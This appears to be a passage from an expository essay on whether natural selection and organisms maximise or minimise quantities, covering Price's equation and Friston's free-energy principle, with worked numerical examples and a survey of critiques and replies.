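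One could reply that populations leave branching points as soon as the right mutants appear, so only the final result counts. Like Hammerstein's streetcar theory, this reply relies on suitable mutations and enough time. It also changes the argument, because if selection maximises something only at the end of a long process, a trait that evolved earlier is not a by-product of that maximum.

As with the wolf's sparing use of energy, a weaker premise is enough to explain the artery: animals whose arteries took less energy to run left more descendants and passed the difference on. Suppose one animal uses 10 units of energy a day on its circulation and leaves 2 offspring, while another uses 8 and leaves 3. If offspring use as much energy as their parents, the average falls from 9 units to (2 × 10 + 3 × 8)/5 = 8.8. Price's equation gives the same change, −0.5/2.5 = −0.2, where −0.5 is the covariance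 of energy use and number of offspring, and 2.5 is the mean number of offspring.

Arteries come to use less energy only because animals whose arteries use less tend to have more offspring. When the covariance between a trait's energy use and number of offspring is positive, selection makes the trait use more energy, as it seems to have done with the peacock's tail. The low energy use of an artery is therefore a by-product of a difference in reproduction between types. This difference can have its effect without any quantity reaching a maximum, or even rising in every generation. It also explains only why arteries use less energy than they used to, not why they should use as little as possible.

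In *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette objects to optimisation as a metaphor for evolution, arguing that the criterion does not exist before the process begins. Bees have colour vision suited to flowers, for example, but flowers also have colours suited to bees' vision, so each changed what counted as an improvement in the other. Survival and reproduction could serve as a permanent criterion, but it would be the same for nematodes and humans, so it could not explain why humans can speak. The weaker premise avoids this objection because it refers to particular ancestors in particular conditions.

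The historical claim therefore holds only in a weaker form. Adapted minimisers in nature exist because of differences in reproduction, but those differences maximise something only in some populations. In the rest, the minimiser is a by-product that arises without a maximiser.

### Selection as elimination

Someone might try to reverse the side-effect claim by describing selection as the removal of the unfit. Ernst Mayr, in *What Evolution Is* (2001), preferred to think of natural selection as non-random elimination. If selection minimises unfitness, the survival of the fittest would be a by-product of minimisation.

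Describing selection as elimination makes it less surprising that organisms are often merely good enough. In a mild year, when few animals die, elimination removes only the worst, and many different types survive. Viability evolution, an engineering method that removes candidates without ranking the survivors, relies on the same idea.

But selection involves more than elimination, because types can also differ in how many offspring they have. Brette imagines an early Earth whose organisms live indefinitely and never reproduce, until one of them starts to multiply. When space runs out, organisms begin to die, all with the same probability. Suppose there are then 100 organisms of each kind, a tenth of them die each year, and the offspring of the reproducers take their places. After 50 years, fewer than one of the original non-reproducers is left, on average, even though they were no more likely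 to die than the reproducers.

The replicator equation treats births and deaths alike. A type that has 3 offspring and loses 1 to early death spreads exactly as fast as a type that has 2 and loses none. One can also rewrite the whole equation in terms of unfitness. If the unfitness of type i is u_i = M − f_i, for some constant M, then

dx_i/dt = x_i(mean u − u_i)

so types with less unfitness than average gain share. This only reverses the sign of fitness and adds a constant, so it cannot show that selection minimises anything in general. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if M is 3, mean unfitness rises from nearly 0 when almost everyone cooperates to 2 when everyone defects.

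## The claim that organisms minimise free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that perception, learning and action all reduce a single quantity he calls free energy. If this free-energy principle is right, minimising is basic to life, and temperature control is just one example. The quantity comes from statistics, and researchers call it variational free energy to distinguish it from thermodynamic free energy, which has a similar formula and falls when a system settles at a fixed temperature. *Improving the Minimum Free Energy Principle to the Maximum Information Efficiency Principle* reports that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used variational free energy to train neural networks in 1993, and that Friston later extended the method to brains and behaviour.

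### Surprise and variational free energy

The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the organism's internal model gives to the observation. An observation with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The internal model assigns probabilities to the possible causes of what the organism senses, and to each observation given each cause. The organism need not be aware of the model. *The Computational Anatomy of Visual Neglect* gives the example of the reflex that controls blood pressure, which implicitly gives a high probability to pressures within a narrow range, so a reading outside that range is surprising. Only a few of an organism's possible states are compatible with life, so an organism that stays alive must keep its average surprise low.

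Surprise is often too hard to calculate. As *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* explains, it requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways in which the observation could have come about. If the surroundings have 40 features that can each be present or absent, there are over a trillion combinations. Variational free energy replaces this sum with an estimate q, which gives each possible cause c a probability:

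F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(c) ln [q(c) / p(c | o)]

The first term is the surprise. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate from the correct posterior, which is the probabilities the causes should have given the observation. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

Suppose a bird hears rustling. In its model, a cat and the wind are equally likely causes, and rustling has a probability of 0.8 if there is a cat and 0.2 if there is only wind. The overall probability of rustling is 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69 nats. The correct posterior is 80% for the cat and 20% for the wind.

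| Estimated probability of a cat | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.22 | 0.92 |

By this measure, jumping to the conclusion that there is a cat is exactly as bad as ignoring the rustling. The bird can also calculate its free energy without knowing the posterior, because the formula simplifies to Σ q(c) ln [q(c) / p(o, c)], where p(o, c) is the probability of the cause and the observation together. This probability is 0.4 for the cat and 0.1 for the wind, so the 50–50 estimate gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is again 0.92.

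Statisticians usually work with −F, which they call the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds ln p(o), the logarithm of the evidence for the model. In the example, it rises from −0.92 to −0.69 as the estimate improves. Minimising free energy is therefore equivalent to maximising this bound.

A better estimate cannot bring free energy below the surprise. To reduce the surprise itself, the organism has to act. Suppose an animal expects surroundings of 20 degrees, its skin registers 24, and its model treats the expectation and the reading as equally reliable. If x is its estimate of the temperature, its free energy is, apart from a constant,

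½(x − 20)² + ½(24 − x)²

Free energy is 8 if the animal sticks to its expectation and 4 if it changes its estimate to 22. If it walks into the shade, where its skin registers 20, free energy can fall to 0. Friston calls perceiving and acting in this way active inference. The two squares are prediction errors, which connects the principle to predictive coding, the hypothesis that layers of the brain exchange predictions and errors. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) dates the formal connection to 2003.

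### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats this objection in a recent book, according to a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*. He concludes that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise, because staying in such a room would be a biological dead end.

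Defenders reply that an unchanging input can still be surprising, because surprise depends on the model. Suppose an animal's model gives 49% to hearing birdsong, 49% to hearing wind and 2% to silent darkness. If it hears birdsong and wind equally often outdoors, its average surprise is only 0.71 nats, even though it cannot predict which will come next. In the dark room it can predict everything, but its surprise stays at 3.9 nats. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some of these expectations are innate. Natural selection has given animals an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar, for example, so an animal that stayed in the room would soon enter states that its model treats as very improbable.

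This answers the objection, but only by using expectations in place of desires. Any set of preferences can be turned into expectations by giving each outcome a probability proportional to e^u, where u is its utility. If food has a utility of 2 and hunger 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%, and their surprises are 0.13 and 2.13 nats. Surprise is then a constant minus utility. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* accordingly presents minimising surprise as an extension of maximising expected utility.

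The reply also explains little if researchers infer the expectations from the behaviour. They would then conclude that an animal that stayed in the dark room expected darkness, and no behaviour could count against the principle. Researchers can avoid this by establishing the expectations independently, for instance from the blood sugar levels at which animals of that species survive.

### Expected free energy

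An organism that is choosing what to do has no observation yet, so it cannot calculate the variational free energy of the result. Friston's theory has it compare plans by their expected free energy instead. In one common form,

expected free energy = expected surprise of the outcomes − expected information gain

The surprise is measured against the outcomes the organism prefers, and the information gain is how much the observations are expected to change the organism's estimate of the hidden causes.

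Suppose food is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door. A rat can face a blank wall, or look through a window and see which door hides the food. Its model assigns a probability of 30% to each of three sights (the wall, food on the left and food on the right) and 10% to anything else, so each of the three has a surprise of 1.20 nats. Facing the wall gives the rat no information about the food, so its expected free energy is 1.20 nats. Looking through the window removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty, which lowers the expected free energy to 0.51, so the rat looks through the window. It would still do so if the model assigned each view through the window any probability above 15%, with the wall kept at 30%.

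*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes this as an elegant solution to the dark-room problem, since a human does not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. The information term gives a further reason to leave, because there is little to learn in a dark room.

It is less clear that seeking information follows from minimising variational free energy. In 2021 Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued that the natural way to extend that quantity to the future would discourage exploration. This is because changing an estimate adds to variational free energy. When the bird moves from 50–50 to 80–20, the change adds 0.19 nats, although a better fit to the rustling more than makes up for it. Expected free energy instead falls as the expected change of estimate grows. So the theory explains curiosity by adding a term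 for that purpose, and the organism maximises that term.

### From persistence to inference

Friston's more ambitious argument concerns anything that persists, with or without a brain. Suppose a system is disturbed at random but spends a stable share of its time in each possible state. Its surprise in a state is now −ln p, where p reflects how much time it spends there. Under certain assumptions, the system's average motion splits into a part that heads towards less surprising states and a part that circulates among equally surprising ones, much as the rock, paper, scissors population circles at a constant product of shares.

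The argument then separates the system's internal states from the external ones by a set of states called a Markov blanket. Once the blanket's states are known, the internal states provide no further information about the external ones. A cell's blanket might include its membrane. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a range of probable external states, so one can treat the average internal state as encoding an estimate of the external states. Friston concludes that the internal states behave as if they were reducing the free energy of this estimate.

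*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies errors in the 2013 version of this argument. Friston's publications had defined a Markov blanket in two ways, by which states influence which and by statistical independence. The paper gives an example with four variables in which the internal and external states don't directly influence each other but remain correlated when the other two variables are held fixed. Another example satisfies both definitions but has no free energy of the required kind. Even where a suitable free energy exists, the system's estimate can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. If the divergence between them is always 5 nats, for instance, free energy has the same slopes as surprise, so a system that reduces one also reduces the other, but its estimate never improves.

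Friston, Da Costa and Parr (*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, 2020) accepted some of these points but denied that they refute the principle. They restricted it to systems that satisfy both definitions, and argued that the size of the divergence doesn't matter as long as it stays roughly constant, but admitted that nothing guarantees this. They also said the principle does not claim that such systems minimise variational free energy, only that their behaviour "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference", which is a much weaker claim than the principle's name suggests. Biehl and his co-authors agree that their counterexamples do not apply to newer versions, in which the average internal state, not the actual one, encodes the estimate. But that average depends only on the blanket, so it is unclear why one should attribute the estimate to the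 inside of the system.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the newer versions on simple linear systems with weak interactions. The required conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, mostly those in which the system and its surroundings affect each other symmetrically, as living things and their surroundings usually do not. The argument also relies on the system's average motion, which poorly predicted what the system did even when the conditions held. In one example, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average motion for a given blanket state points away from it. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one organism will do.

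Researchers replying to the mathematical criticism accept it. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) work out when blankets exist and argue that they may be common in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. Whether real organisms are like this is an open question. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) argues that linear systems settle down, so the principle explains little about them. He conjectures that it would work better if it described whole paths instead of states.

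### Law, method or redescription

Supporters disagree about what kind of claim the principle is. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) treats it as a law, calling free-energy minimisation "a physical necessity for any system that persists over time". *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) treats it as a method for modelling a lasting system as if it minimised free energy. In a 2018 interview, Friston compared the free-energy principle to the principle of least action and said that it cannot be falsified, although one can ask whether particular systems conform to it.

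The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that the free energy principle is a piece of mathematics that does not by itself describe the world. Scientists can use it to make claims about bacteria or brains only by adding assumptions about them, which experiments then test. On this view, it is a mistake to praise the principle as a discovery about life or to condemn it as unfalsifiable.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a related criticism of Markov blankets. In statistics, where the concept originated, a variable's Markov blanket is the set of other variables in a model that one needs to predict it. Suppose a model contains rain, wet streets and skidding cars, and rain causes skidding only by wetting the streets. The wetness of the streets then separates the rain from the skidding, but it is not the boundary of an object. Bruineberg and his colleagues argue that treating a blanket as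 the real edge of an organism requires assumptions that the mathematics does not provide.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that a range of positions lies between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries. Maxwell Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston answered in the same year that the principle is a model, but a model of systems that behave as if they were modelling their surroundings. This answers the charge that they confuse a model with the world, but it does not show that any particular system contains an estimate of its surroundings, which one would need to know to say that the system makes inferences.

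*The myth of the Bayesian brain*, published in 2025, argues that the free energy principle is so universal that it cannot be tested. In *A Tale of Two Principles*, Guénin--Carlut (2026) describes a "fierce debate" in which researchers have taken every position from realism to treating the principle as a mere instrument. He defends it as an account of how an organism regulates itself while its organisation stays the same, but does not regard the original version as a complete theory of life, because he thinks a different formulation is needed for how organisms build and rebuild that organisation.

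### Whether a maximiser explains the minimising

The evidence lower bound is only free energy with its sign changed, so it cannot be the maximiser that the side-effect claim requires. Sakthivadivel's version offers another candidate, the method of maximum calibre, which chooses the probabilities of a system's possible paths so that their entropy is as high as the known averages allow. But this is a rule for the modeller. Someone who knows only that a die averages 3.5 will, by a similar rule, give each face a probability of one sixth, and this does not make the die maximise anything.

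If the principle only redescribes whatever persists, there may be no minimiser to explain. A state counts as unsurprising because the system is often in it, so surprise, like Conley's function, is constructed from where the process goes. The principle would then not count against the side-effect claim. But if a brain compares predictions with signals and adjusts itself to reduce the errors, it is a minimiser in the same sense as the body's temperature control, and its mechanism need not maximise anything. Only experiments on brains could establish that they work this way, because the general argument about persistence would apply equally to a brain that worked differently.

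The historical reading of the side-effect claim concerns where the expectations come from. A fish that expects to return to its home stream and a fish that expects to stay at sea can keep their surprise equally low by doing what they expect. Salmon expect to return, if "expect" is the right word, because ancestors that returned left more descendants. Free energy does not explain why they have this expectation, and neither does their survival as individuals, since most Pacific salmon die soon after spawning.

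Selection can explain the salmon's expectations by differences in reproduction, without being either a minimiser or a maximiser. A defender of the principle could reply that selection also minimises free energy, over generations instead of moments. Friston, Da Costa and Parr equate fitness with surprise in a remark about evolution, and *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (2025) fits both selection and Friston's models into one mathematical framework. But two processes can share a framework without both lowering a fixed quantity. If surprise is negative fitness, selection raises average surprise in the Prisoner's Dilemma as defectors take over.
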